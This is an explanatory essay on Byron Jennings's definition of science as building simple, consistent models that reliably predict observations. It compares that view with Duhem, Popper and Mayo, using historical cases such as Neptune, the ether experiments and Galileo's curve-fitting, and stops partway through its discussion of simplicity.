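# Science as building simple models that predict observations, and what that definition leaves out

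## What does the definition say, and where does it come from?

Philosophers of science study what science is, how scientists test their ideas, and how much confidence the results deserve. One of their oldest problems is to define science by identifying what astronomers and chemists do that astrologers and alchemists did not. In the early seventeenth century, Francis Bacon held that scientists work from accumulated observations to general laws, a procedure philosophers call induction. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper replied that observations can never establish a law, and that scientists propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them, a procedure called falsification. Others define science by the explanations it provides, or by a rule that scientists may appeal only to natural causes.

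The Canadian physicist Byron Jennings defined science in *The Scientific Method* (2007) as "the construction of parsimonious, internally consistent models that can reliably predict future observations". The definition condenses a longer argument from his paper *On the Nature of Science* (2007), published in *Physics in Canada*. Many of the examples that explain the definition also come from that paper. Jennings (born 1951) is a nuclear theorist who has headed the theory group at TRIUMF, Canada's national laboratory for particle and nuclear physics, and who later wrote *In Defense of Scientism* (2015). Mark Buchanan quoted the definition in *Nature Physics* in February 2009, according to Today in Science History's *Byron K. Jennings Quotes*.

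### Hume and the retreat from certainty

Jennings starts from doubt, as Descartes did. People can be certain that they think, exist and observe, and perhaps of the theorems of pure mathematics, which concern logical systems and not the world. All other beliefs about the world depend on assumptions, including the assumption that a world exists outside the mind. Jennings proposes to make these assumptions openly, call them models, and test them.

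The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that testing can never make a model certain. Someone who has seen only black crows cannot deduce that every crow is black, since the next one may be white. The regularity of nature so far doesn't close the gap, because it is also a fact about the past, and using it to predict the future assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question. In 1905, for example, Einstein's papers showed that classical mechanics held only within limits, despite two centuries of success. Jennings accepts Hume's conclusion and gives up on permanent laws. Scientists can still compare tentative models with one another, even though they can never prove one. But this answers only part of Hume's argument, which applies to probable conclusions about the future as much as to certain ones. Relying on a model because it has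 predicted well so far is still reasoning from past to future, and the word "reliably" in the definition is justified only if that inference is good. Jennings doesn't defend the inference, though no rival account of science has an agreed defense of it either.

### The parts of the definition

Jennings applies the word "model" to any construct that people use to describe or predict observations. The simplest example in Jennings's papers is a road map. A driver on 16th Avenue in Vancouver with a map can predict that Vine Street, Yew Street and Arbutus Street will come up, and can check the prediction by looking out of the window. Hooke's law of springs, the theory of evolution and general relativity are also models. So is a paradigm, the historian Thomas Kuhn's word for the whole set of assumptions and methods that researchers in a field share. Special creation counts too, because the word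 doesn't imply that a model is good. The rest of the definition has to separate good models from bad ones.

Jennings had two reasons for preferring "model" to "theory". The first is that "theory" often means a hunch outside science, and opponents of evolution have used this ambiguity. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, a Pennsylvania court case over the teaching of evolution, the defendants formally denied that the term has a distinct meaning in science. The second is that "model" implies approximation. It makes sense to ask how closely a model airplane resembles the real one, but not whether it is a fact. Similarly, a flat road map ignores the curvature of the Earth, but this causes no problems within a city.

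An observation is any sensory input. It may come directly from the senses, through an instrument such as Galileo's telescope, or from an experiment in which researchers manipulate the conditions to isolate one effect. Jennings's extreme example is ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva that is about the size of a five-story building and is the work of some 1,500 physicists from 36 countries. Nobody can interpret the output of such a machine without a model of the machine, and the same was true of the telescope. Some of Galileo's opponents objected that he was seeing artifacts of the instrument. Jennings thinks the objection was reasonable, since telescopes do add features, such as rings around a bright point of light.

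On 16th Avenue the observation is a street sign, and to read it the driver also needs a small model, that the sign gives the right name. City crews make mistakes, and a damaged sign for Vine Street may read only "ne Street". So when the map and the sign disagree, the driver knows that something is wrong but not yet what. This is a small example of the argument about testing for which philosophers chiefly remember the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Jennings holds that observations exist independently of models and get only their meaning from them. TRIUMF's *The Scientific Method*, a poster he made in 2013, illustrates this with a chess position, which has meaning only for someone with a model of how the game works. A person who had never heard of chess would still see the same pieces on the same squares.

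Internal consistency means that a model must not predict both an outcome and its opposite. If a map labels one corner Yew Street on one sheet and Arbutus Street on the next, a driver can't tell which sign to expect, and the mapmaker can claim success whichever of the two turns up. Jennings requires a model's rules to lead unambiguously to testable predictions, but does not require the model to seem reasonable. Leibniz, Huygens and even Newton, Jennings points out, thought it unreasonable that gravity should act at a distance, and when Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1915, geologists had fair grounds for doubting that continents could plow through the oceans. Because the consistency need only be internal, scientists can keep using two models that contradict each other, as physicists do with quantum field theory and general relativity, provided that each is consistent by itself.

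Parsimony means having no more assumptions than the predictions require. Every model has endless rivals that add assumptions but make the same predictions. A map with an invisible unicorn at each intersection would guide drivers as well as the plain one, and no observation could favor either. Jennings drops the unicorns because people judge scientific models by their predictions and the unicorns contribute none. Parsimony is also a way to compare models by how many correct predictions they make for a given number of assumptions. If the city builds a new street, the mapmaker can add it without making the map much more complex, but a map that needed a separate correction for every block would no longer predict anything. On the 2013 poster, Jennings even ranks simplicity above fitting the data, illustrating this with a smooth curve that is kept simple at the expense of missing some of the measured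 points.

The remaining words, "reliably predict future observations", are the most important part of the definition. In Jennings's view, scientists must also describe what people have already observed, but that is easy. Someone can explain the proton's mass by saying that God made it that way, and can then say the same about the electron and the color of the sky. This answer fits every past observation but predicts nothing about the next one. A model can still describe a past event, as long as the observation that tests it is yet to be made. To test the model that Napoleon died of arsenic poisoning, a chemist can look for arsenic in a surviving sample of his hair, and investigators of a plane crash can work out from each account of the crash what they should find in the debris. History, geology and evolutionary biology therefore fall within the definition if their models have consequences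 for evidence that nobody has yet examined.

"Reliably" has to refer to a record over many cases, because one correct forecast may be luck and one failure may be due to a bad street sign. Jennings does not specify how long the record must be.

### Error control

Such a record is only as good as the observations in it, but the definition omits error control, which its author, Jennings, considers essential. Jennings describes error control as what distinguishes science from superstition and pseudoscience, a distinction one would have expected the definition itself to make.

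Jennings writes in the earlier paper that most exciting new results are wrong. His examples include the canals on Mars, polywater (a supposed new form of water) and cold fusion. Researchers' first safeguard against such errors is their own care. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the treatment, so their hopes cannot influence the results. Physicists do something similar in a blind analysis, deciding how to process the data before they see the answer.

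Other people must also be able to get the same result. Jennings wants each repetition to differ from the original as much as possible, because an exact copy would also copy the mistakes. A second driver strengthens the case against the map by asking a resident, not by reading the same damaged sign. Jennings's main example is the search for the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves traveled. If the Earth moves through an ether, its motion should shift a pattern of interfering light beams by an amount that physicists could calculate. In 1881 Albert Michelson could show only that any shift was at most half of that amount. He and Edward Morley lowered the limit to 0.025 of the predicted shift in 1887. Dayton Miller reported a real shift of 0.077 in 1926, but an experiment by Joos lowered the limit to 0.0027 in 1930. Physicists could set Miller's result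 aside without identifying his mistake, because a real effect stands out more clearly as instruments improve, and this one disappeared. A later reanalysis pointed to temperature differences in the apparatus. Jennings regards a signal that stays at the edge of detection, however good the equipment becomes, as a sure sign of pseudoscience.

The last safeguard is peer review, in which Jennings includes scientists' informal discussions with colleagues before they submit a paper and other researchers' scrutiny after it appears. Jennings thinks both are much more important than the reports of a journal's anonymous referees. An important paper is probably correct because many people have looked hard for errors in it, and by the same reasoning a paper that few people have studied deserves more suspicion.

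Jennings claims that the rest of the scientific method follows from the definition. This holds for error control in a practical sense, since people who want reliable predictions will learn from experience that they need blinding, repetition and critics. But a reader with only the definition could not tell a careful laboratory from a careless one until the careless one's predictions began to fail.

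### What Jennings left out

Several ideas that figure in most accounts of science are missing from the definition, and Jennings omitted them on purpose:

- Explanation, because an explanation is whatever gives hearers the impression that they understand, and hearers differ.
- Naturalism, because what scientists have reason to exclude is any assumption without predictive power, whether or not it is supernatural.
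- Induction, because no finite run of observations proves a general law, and no procedure leads from observations to a new model.
- Falsification, because a failed prediction may be the fault of an auxiliary assumption, such as the accuracy of the street sign, and so rarely refutes a model by itself.
- Ultimate reality, because the observations would be the same whether or not an objective world lay behind them.
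- Truth, because every model is approximate, so that one can sensibly ask how accurate it is and not whether it is a fact.

Jennings regards most of the rival accounts as approximations that work for a limited range of cases, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Induction, for example, describes well enough how someone comes to believe that crows are black, but it describes very badly how Einstein arrived at general relativity. Jennings does not keep to the exclusions perfectly. The 2013 poster includes the instruction to create a model "to explain the observations", on the same sheet as a list of concepts that Jennings thinks obscure matters: realism, naturalism, fact and truth.

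### Older relatives

Little in the definition was new in 2007. Jennings traces the practice of building a model and testing it against observation to the Franciscan friar Roger Bacon and his *Opus majus* of 1267. The idea that a model only needs to match the observations is much older. Greek astronomers set out to "save the phenomena", which meant finding combinations of circular motions that would reproduce the wandering paths of the planets. Duhem argued that many of them left it to philosophers to decide whether those circular motions were real, though later historians have disputed his reading.

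The Lutheran theologian Andreas Osiander applied the same idea to Copernicus. He oversaw the printing of *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* in 1543 and added an unsigned preface saying that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, so long as calculations from them agree with the observations. Copernicus believed that the Earth moves, and Osiander probably wrote the preface as much to guard against hostile theologians as to state a philosophy of astronomy. Duhem later drew a more careful conclusion, in a passage quoted in *Anti-Scepticism and Epistemic Humility in Pierre Duhem's Philosophy of Science* (Gueguen and Psillos, 2017). He argued that if Copernicus's hypotheses save all the known phenomena, they may be true, but it does not follow that they are, since nobody has shown that no other hypotheses would do as well.

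Parsimony has a forerunner in the "economy of thought" of Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher. Mach held that scientists replace a mass of separate facts with a compact rule from which they can recover the facts at need. One of his examples was the bending of light as it passes from air into glass or water. Nobody has to remember how far a ray bends in each of countless cases, because one formula covers them all:

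sin α / sin β = n

Here α is the angle of the incoming ray and β that of the bent ray, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface, and n is a fixed number for each pair of materials. Mach valued simplicity because it saves mental labor. Jennings also mentions ease of use, but mainly wants to remove assumptions that yield no predictions. Mach refused to accept molecules, which in his day were a theoretical construct that no one could observe. Under Jennings's standard, however, a model can include molecules as soon as they improve its predictions, even if no one can observe them.

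The definition's wording is closest to a 1955 remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that the sciences hardly even try to interpret and "mainly make models". In the passage that MacTutor's *John von Neumann* reproduces, he defines a model as a mathematical construct that, with some verbal interpretation added, describes observed phenomena. He says that its only justification is that people expect it to work, and that it must be rather simple in relation to how much it describes. Jennings's sentence is very close to this, but it doesn't require mathematics, so road maps qualify as models, and it emphasizes observations not yet made.

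### Duhem's theory and Jennings's models

Duhem gave the most developed of the earlier versions in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, which first appeared in French in 1906. He defined a physical theory as "a system of mathematical propositions deduced from a small number of principles", whose aim is to represent a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that a physical theory is an explanation.

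Gueguen and Psillos describe four steps in Duhem's account of how physicists build such a theory. Physicists first define quantities that they can measure. People can feel that one body is as warm as another, or warmer, but cannot add warmths together, so physicists introduce temperature, a number that is equal for equally warm bodies and higher for warmer ones. They then choose hypotheses that connect these quantities, deduce the consequences mathematically, and compare the consequences with experiment. Duhem compared the benefit to that of filing a heap of documents, which leaves their content unchanged but lets a researcher find the one they need.

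Duhem and Jennings both exclude explanation, but for different reasons. Duhem takes explaining to mean revealing the reality beneath appearances, which requires a prior view of what reality consists of. Physicists who tried to explain would therefore have to take their standards from metaphysics and would inherit its unending disputes. Jennings objects that people who hear an explanation cannot agree on when they have understood something.

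They also disagree, at least on the surface, about the word "model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* recounts that Duhem attacked model building, particularly James Clerk Maxwell's, because it pleases the imagination but does not satisfy reason. Part of the disagreement is over vocabulary. Duhem mainly meant the mechanical devices with which British physicists pictured electricity and magnetism, and Jennings would count Duhem's own abstract theories as models. But Duhem also objected that the British accepted several mutually inconsistent models of the same laws. Jennings's definition permits this because it requires consistency only within each model. Jennings too would like to see a single model of everything eventually, but doubts that anyone will reach it.

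Jennings's main addition is to put prediction into the definition. Duhem's theorist represents laws that experimenters have already found, and his 1906 definition does not mention future observations. Jennings also widens the scope, applying one standard to planetary orbits, fossils and the streets of Vancouver. Duhem confined his analysis to physics, with its measuring instruments and mathematics, and declined to follow friends who extended it to history and theology.

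Duhem did value prediction, and the deepest disagreement between them is about how he used it. He hoped that physical theory was gradually approaching what he called a natural classification, an arrangement of laws that reflects real relations among things, even if the things themselves stay hidden. The "highest test" of such a classification, in the words that Gueguen and Psillos quote, is to use it to predict results that only the future will reveal. When an experiment confirms them, physicists grow more confident that the order in the theory matches an order in the world. Duhem admitted that neither logic nor experiment could justify this hope, so he looked for support in the history of physics, where he saw separate theories merging into an increasingly unified whole. Liston (2017), in *Duhem*, reexamined these historical arguments with the benefit of hindsight, as a test case for the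 now common practice of drawing philosophical conclusions from history.

Looking at the same history, Jennings finds that predictions improve from one model to the next, while the accompanying pictures of reality are adopted and discarded. Physicists gave up caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, but kept the results about heat engines that Sadi Carnot had derived with its help. Jennings sees no obvious convergence among the pictures and advises against taking them too seriously. The two physicists therefore differ sharply on Einstein's relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem condemned it as a break with the past. Jennings considers it a clear example of progress because it needed fewer assumptions than the ether theories, made more correct predictions, and kept classical mechanics as a good approximation for slow-moving bodies, which is the only continuity Jennings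 expects.

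## Why rank models by their predictions instead of trying to falsify them?

### Popper's asymmetry

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, accepted Hume's argument that no number of observations can prove a general law. But he pointed out that a single counterexample can refute one, as a white crow refutes the claim that all crows are black. Every law of nature rules something out. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and a single working one would refute it. Popper therefore counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

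As a young man in Vienna, Popper was impressed by the contrast between Einstein's theory and the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. Einstein had predicted that light would bend as it passed the Sun, which was very improbable by Newtonian standards, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements could have shown that he was wrong. The psychoanalytic theories seemed to Popper to fit any human behavior. He concluded that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favor only if it was risky. He called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", by which he did not mean that it was probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he even preferred improbable theories, because a theory with more content can go wrong in more ways and is easier to test.

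Popper also thought that one counterexample is logically enough to refute a theory but never enough in practice, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault. Scientists have to decide which observation reports to accept, and he compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and remains open to appeal. He did not expect them to abandon a refuted theory until they had a better one. In a passage Jennings quotes, he writes that scientists can never be sure they have found the truth but can usually tell which of two competing theories is better.

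That is already close to ranking, and Jennings concedes that his difference with Popper is partly one of emphasis. He objects that falsification, taken simply, sorts models into only two classes. Aristotle's dynamics, Newton's mechanics, special relativity and general relativity all fail for objects as small as atoms, so all four count as falsified. But for the motion of large objects, each is more accurate than the one before it, and anyone choosing between them needs to know that order.

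### Where is the error?

Jennings's other objection comes from Duhem. Nobody can draw a prediction from a model alone, so a test has this form:

1. The model M and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together imply the observation O.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of M, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

The argument is valid, but it does not show which hypothesis is false. Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954), a translated extract from his 1906 book, gives the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Combined with further assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Many physicists concluded that the projectile theory was false, but Duhem replied that the fault might lie in the assumptions about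 attraction and repulsion. He thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to.

In another of Duhem's cases, Otto Wiener set out to refute Franz Neumann's view of the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Neumann's view implied that light and dark bands would appear on a photographic plate, and none appeared. But Wiener had assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's view fits the result if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the seat of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel separately.

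In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, even in logic. Philosophers often call the two arguments the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but the editors of an anthology that reprints Duhem's chapter consider them too different in scope to be a single thesis. The philosopher Larry Laudan, whose essay they introduce, argues that such claims are either true and harmless or dramatic and false. The harmless claim is that logic alone never forces scientists to give up a particular assumption. The schema doesn't support the dramatic claim that scientists never have a good reason to give up one assumption rather than another.

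Popper answered that scientists test piecemeal. They take some background knowledge for granted, question it when difficulties arise, and usually find out which assumption is at fault by repeated tests. This is good advice, but repeated tests only give evidence about which assumption is more likely to be wrong, and weighing that evidence means comparing one set of assumptions with another.

### Neptune and Vulcan

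Astronomers met this problem twice with Newton's law of gravity. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from the law and the pull of the known planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviations, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

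The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than Newton's law implies. In 1859 Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They should have seen it crossing the face of the Sun, and a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have disturbed its other neighbors too. Astronomers looked for decades and found nothing. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting any quantity to fit.

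In the first case the auxiliary assumption was wrong, and in the second the law was. An astronomer in 1860 could not have told which was which from the form of the two proposals. Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis because observers could check its consequences, and they gave it up because those checks failed.

*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) reconstructs both episodes in terms of probability. Costa treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one composite model and calculates how probable that model makes the observations. Dividing this probability by the one from a rival model gives the likelihood ratio. If a model has an adjustable quantity, such as the mass of an unseen planet, Costa averages the probability over the values that quantity might have had, and statisticians call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. On this view, scientists eliminate a model only by comparing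 it with a rival that makes the observations vastly more probable.

For Neptune, Costa follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes and compares two accounts of Uranus's deviations: an unseen planet and mere errors of measurement. The Bayes factor in favor of the planet is

B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]

Here z is the strength of the planet's predicted pattern in the deviations, divided by the uncertainty in measuring that strength. The quantity λ depends on how wide a range of strengths the astronomer allowed beforehand. If that range is ten times the measurement uncertainty, λ is 100. With z at 5, the data then favor the planet by about 24,000 to 1. With z at only 1, they favor measurement error by about 6 to 1, because the first factor in the formula penalizes the planet hypothesis for its flexibility. A scientist can therefore add an auxiliary assumption, but it has to improve the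 fit enough to outweigh this penalty.

The calculation shows less about Newton's law than Costa suggests. Both hypotheses include the law, so the result can't show that Newton's law predicted the deviations better than a different law of gravity, which some astronomers of the time considered. The calculation also treats the planet's position as known, although Le Verrier had to work it out from the same deviations. Galle's sighting of the planet supplied the missing evidence, because neither measurement error nor an altered law gave anyone a reason to expect a planet at that spot. Costa does compare two laws for Mercury, and there general relativity beats Newton's law plus Vulcan by more than 10^17 to 1.

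### The ether and Miller's contrary result

The search for the ether was less tidy, because a respected physicist reported a result that contradicted the eventual winner. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), describe an apparatus mounted on a sandstone block 1.5 meters square, which floated on mercury so that they could turn it smoothly. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and reflected each half back and forth until its path was equivalent to an arm of about eleven meters. Where the halves met again they formed interference fringes, a pattern of light and dark bands. If the Earth was moving through a stationary ether at its orbital speed v, turning the block through a right angle should have shifted the fringes by

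2D × v²/c² = 2 × (2 × 10⁷) × 10⁻⁸ = 0.4

of the distance between them. D is the length of the arm in wavelengths of light, and v is about one ten-thousandth of c, the speed of light. Michelson and Morley found that any shift could not be much greater than 0.01.

Michelson and Morley concluded that an ether at rest, which Augustin Fresnel had assumed to explain a yearly displacement in the apparent positions of the stars, was untenable, but not that there was no ether. They also suggested trying again on a mountaintop. Other physicists changed the auxiliary assumptions. Some proposed that the Earth drags the ether along with it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Jennings notes that a high school textbook of 1902 still defined physics as the science of matter, motion and "vibrations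 in the ether".

In Jennings's view, both rescues made the ether model less predictive. A partly dragged ether is compatible with a wide range of shifts where the original model gave a single number, and the contraction was an extra assumption that led to no other new predictions. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, because the contraction hypothesis did lead to at least one experiment. Miller (1933), in *The Ether-Drift Experiment and the Determination of the Absolute Motion*, recounts that he and Morley built a much larger instrument of pine in 1902 to test whether wood and sandstone contract differently, and saw no clear difference. But once Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists could derive the same null result without the ether or a separate assumption about contraction. Lorentz and Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics, so the advantage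 of Einstein's theory was largely that it needed fewer assumptions.

Dayton Miller then took the experiment to Mount Wilson in California. His light path was long enough that the Earth's orbital speed should have produced a shift of about 1.12 fringes. In four series of observations in 1925 and 1926, he found shifts between 0.104 and 0.152 fringes, equivalent to speeds of 9.3 to 11.2 kilometers per second, compared with the Earth's orbital speed of 30. Miller was careful. Over the years he took more than 200,000 readings in his ether experiments, walking in a small circle in the dark for about 160 miles in total.

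On the simplest reading of Popper, Miller had refuted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the result, if sound, would refute it. The *Introduction to Volume 15* of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein quotes his letter to the physicist Robert Millikan, in which he attributed the result to sources of error and added, "Otherwise the entire theory of relativity collapses like a house of cards". Einstein suspected that differences in air temperature were responsible. In a letter of May 1926, Miller agreed that a difference of a tenth of a degree along the light path would produce a shift as large as the one he had observed, but he continued to believe the effect was real.

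Other physicists did what Popper would later recommend and tested the suspect parts of the package. Roy Kennedy at Caltech repeated the experiment with an apparatus four to five times as sensitive as Miller's and found no drift. Auguste Piccard took an interferometer up in a balloon and also found no support for Miller, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Miller Rebuttal* (2018). Eddington asked why, if the drift depended on altitude, the displacement of the stars was the same at mountain observatories as at sea level. *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* report that some of Einstein's correspondents were suspicious that Miller would not say which motion of the solar system his data implied, since a definite answer would have exposed his model to a test.

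In 1925 Miller announced that the solar system was moving toward a point in the northern sky. By 1933 he had reversed the direction and put the speed at roughly 200 kilometers per second, without explaining why his instrument showed only about 10. A model has little predictive power left if its direction can be reversed and its speed needs an unexplained twentyfold reduction to match the measurements.

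Roberts identified the actual mistake much later, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result* (2006). Roberts thought the reanalysis that blamed temperature had shown only a loose correlation, and went back to the raw readings. In one typical run the fringes drifted by about six fringe widths, while the supposed signal was about 0.06 of a fringe width. The false assumption among A₁, …, Aₙ was that this drift was steady, which led Miller to correct for it by subtracting a straight line. The drift departed from a straight line by as much as half a fringe, and Miller's averaging turned this irregularity into a smooth wave with exactly the period he expected of a real signal. Each averaged point was uncertain by about 0.7 of a fringe. When Roberts modeled the drift properly, no signal remained, and the data limited any motion through an ether to at most 6 kilometers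 per second.

Physicists in 1926 did not know this, but they were still right to prefer relativity. They were comparing relativity plus an unidentified fault in one apparatus with Miller's drift plus some reason why more sensitive instruments had not detected it. The first combination fit the whole range of observations better. Some physicists, though, had decided before they could make that comparison. Max Born told Einstein in 1922 that he did not believe a word of the rumors from Mount Wilson. Jennings defends this kind of confidence by arguing that a successful model is often a good guide to which results other people will be able to reproduce. Scientists still have to judge how far a model's past success justifies trusting it, and they can get that wrong.

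### Ranking and the null model

Jennings writes that "observations do not kill models, models do", a parody of the American gun lobby's slogan. Scientists use observations to rank models, and they drop a model when another ranks above it.

A ranking needs at least two models, and Jennings's null model can always be one of them. Under the null model, every outcome of an observation is equally possible. A model that makes some correct predictions and no false ones ranks above it, and a model that makes only false predictions ranks below it. Jennings also describes a version in which all past observations are brute facts and any future outcome is possible. This version ranks equally with the answer that God made things that way.

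Most real models have both successes and failures, and Jennings gives no general formula for them. Likelihood ratios fill the gap. Suppose that an observation has ten possible outcomes. The null model gives each a probability of 0.1. A rival gives 0.7 to one favored outcome and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other nine, so that each gets 0.033. Ten observations follow, and seven match the favored outcome. Each match multiplies the rival's standing against the null model by 0.7/0.1, or 7. Each miss multiplies it by 0.033/0.1, which is the same as dividing by 3. The overall ratio is

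7⁷ / 3³ = 823,543 / 27 ≈ 30,500

The rival is ahead by about 30,000 to 1 despite three misses. With four matches out of ten it would still be ahead by about 3 to 1, but with only three matches it would fall behind.

The arithmetic also shows how falsification fits in. A bolder model that gave the favored outcome a probability of 0.99 would gain slightly more from each match, but each miss would divide its standing by 90. After seven matches and three misses, it would lead the null model by only 13 to 1. If a model gives the favored outcome a probability of 1, the first miss reduces its standing to zero, and no later success can restore it. Refutation as Popper's logic describes it is therefore the limiting case of ranking, where the model allows no exceptions and nobody doubts the observation. Scientists sometimes come close to this. Jennings's example is minimal SU(5), a theory meant to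 unify three of the forces of particle physics, which physicists abandoned because protons did not decay as it predicted.

The null model isn't entirely neutral, because what "equally likely" means depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. A driver who expects Yew Street could list ten possible street names and give each a probability of 0.1, or list only "Yew Street" and "some other street" and give each 0.5. The same correct prediction looks much more impressive against the first list. This doesn't affect a comparison between two serious models, because the null model cancels out.

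### Severe tests and poor rivals

A follower of Popper can object that beating the null model by 30,000 to 1 is easy, because almost any model can do it by capturing one obvious regularity, such as that noon is usually warmer than midnight. A long record of successes shows little if every competent rival would have had the same successes. Costa accepts this and defines a severe test as one in which the competing models assign sharply different probabilities to the same result. The further the likelihood ratio is from 1, the more severe the test, and the ratio has to compare the model with its best available rival.

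Costa presents this as the mathematical completion of Popper's idea, but Popper would probably have disagreed. He denied that scientists should seek probable theories, because the surest way to make a theory probable is to give it very little content. Likelihood ratios partly meet his concern, since a vague model spreads its probability over many outcomes and gives little to the one that occurs. But to get from the ratio to a final probability, Costa also needs a probability for each model before the evidence, and Popper rejected those.

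The American philosopher Deborah Mayo develops severity in a different direction in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). She argues that data support a claim only if the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee this. After seeing the ten observations above, someone could construct a model in which exactly that sequence was bound to occur. The model would give the data a probability of 1 and beat the null model by ten billion to 1, but it would have passed no test, because its inventor would have found an equally perfect model for any other sequence.

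A defender of likelihood ratios can reply that this model is one of ten billion, one for each possible sequence. Someone who gave them all equal weight beforehand would have given the actual sequence a probability of one in ten billion, the same as under the null model, so the rigged model's advantage disappears. This reply works, but it relies on counting the models that the inventor might have proposed, which is close to Mayo's question about what would have happened if the data had been different. Jennings would exclude the rigged model more directly, because it makes no prediction about the eleventh observation.

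Another weakness of ranking, which better tests alone do not remove, is that the best model in a set may still be bad. Suppose that the model with the 0.7 probability then predicts 100 observations and gets 40 right. It now beats the null model by about 150,000 to 1. But if the model were correct, it should have got about 70 right, and the chance of 40 or fewer would be less than one in a billion. Only comparing the two models would miss this, while checking the leading model against its own predictions would show that it was seriously wrong, even with no third model to replace it. Duhem made a related point when he denied that an experiment could be "crucial". Eliminating every hypothesis but one proves the remaining one only if the list was complete, and physicists never know that it is.

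Jennings can easily accept the extra check, since it too compares predictions with observations. But accepting it means using falsification for some of what ranking was supposed to do. For 56 years after Le Verrier's report on Mercury, Newton's law had no serious rival and would have come first in any ranking. But astronomers knew from the 43-arcsecond discrepancy that something was false, either in the law or in the assumptions used with it, and they looked for the error long before anyone had a better model.

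## Why prefer simpler models, and how is simplicity measured?

Jennings can remove the invisible unicorns from a road map without changing its predictions. But he also appeals to simplicity when models make different predictions. His 2013 poster shows a smooth curve, though a more complicated one would pass through every point. Preferring the smooth curve needs a reason, which depends on what "simple" means.

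### What is there to count?

Philosophers call the preference for simplicity Ockham's razor, after the fourteenth-century English philosopher William of Ockham. The best-known wording is that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that these words do not occur in Ockham's writings. They also cover only one of the things people mean when they call a model simple:

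- It has few adjustable quantities, meaning numbers that the model leaves open and the data have to fix. A straight line has two, its height and its slope, and a parabola has three.
- It has few principles, as when Newton covered falling stones and orbiting planets with one law of gravity.
- It has few kinds of thing in it. A chemistry of four elements is simpler in this sense than a chemistry of more than ninety.
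- It has a short description, in words or in symbols.

Keeping a theory's laws simple can conflict with keeping down the number of things it posits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the example of Neptune. Le Verrier kept the laws of motion simple by adding a planet, while an astronomer who refused to add it would have needed a more complicated law. It also matters whether one counts individual things or kinds of thing, since Neptune was one more planet but not a new kind of object. Even kinds are hard to count, because it isn't obvious whether a new particle made of familiar constituents is a new kind of particle.

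Norton finds the same problem with a jar of gas. According to the molecular theory, the jar contains about 10²⁴ molecules, and according to the older continuum theory, it contains a continuous fluid. The continuum theory is far simpler if the fluid counts as one thing, but the molecular theory is simpler if the fluid counts as infinitely many parts, since it can be divided without end.

Jennings measures simplicity by the number of predictions per assumption, and so marks the ether model down for the contraction that FitzGerald and Lorentz added. This comparison needs no real counting, because the new model has all the assumptions of the old one and one more. Comparing the ether model with special relativity is harder, since each has assumptions that the other lacks. Einstein began with two postulates: that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that light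 travels at the same speed whatever the motion of its source. Without changing the theory's predictions, someone could join these with an "and" and count one assumption, or split the first into a postulate about mechanics and another about electricity and light, and count three.

Predictions are no easier to count than assumptions. Relativity implies that the fringes in Michelson and Morley's experiment will not shift. This could count as one prediction, one for each angle of the sandstone block, or one for each angle on each day of the year. Jennings gives no rule for what counts as a single assumption or a single prediction, and without one, "predictions per assumption" cannot be calculated. Adjustable quantities are the easiest of the four to count, and the best-developed mathematical arguments for simplicity begin with them.

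### Overfitting

In 1608 Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights, let it shoot off the end and fall, and measured how far it traveled horizontally. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, fit two curves to the seven distances in one of his notebooks. A quadratic, with three adjustable quantities, comes close to all seven points, while a sixth-degree polynomial, with seven, passes through them exactly. The polynomial is still the worse law, because its predictions are reliable only very near the measured points and become implausible for greater heights.

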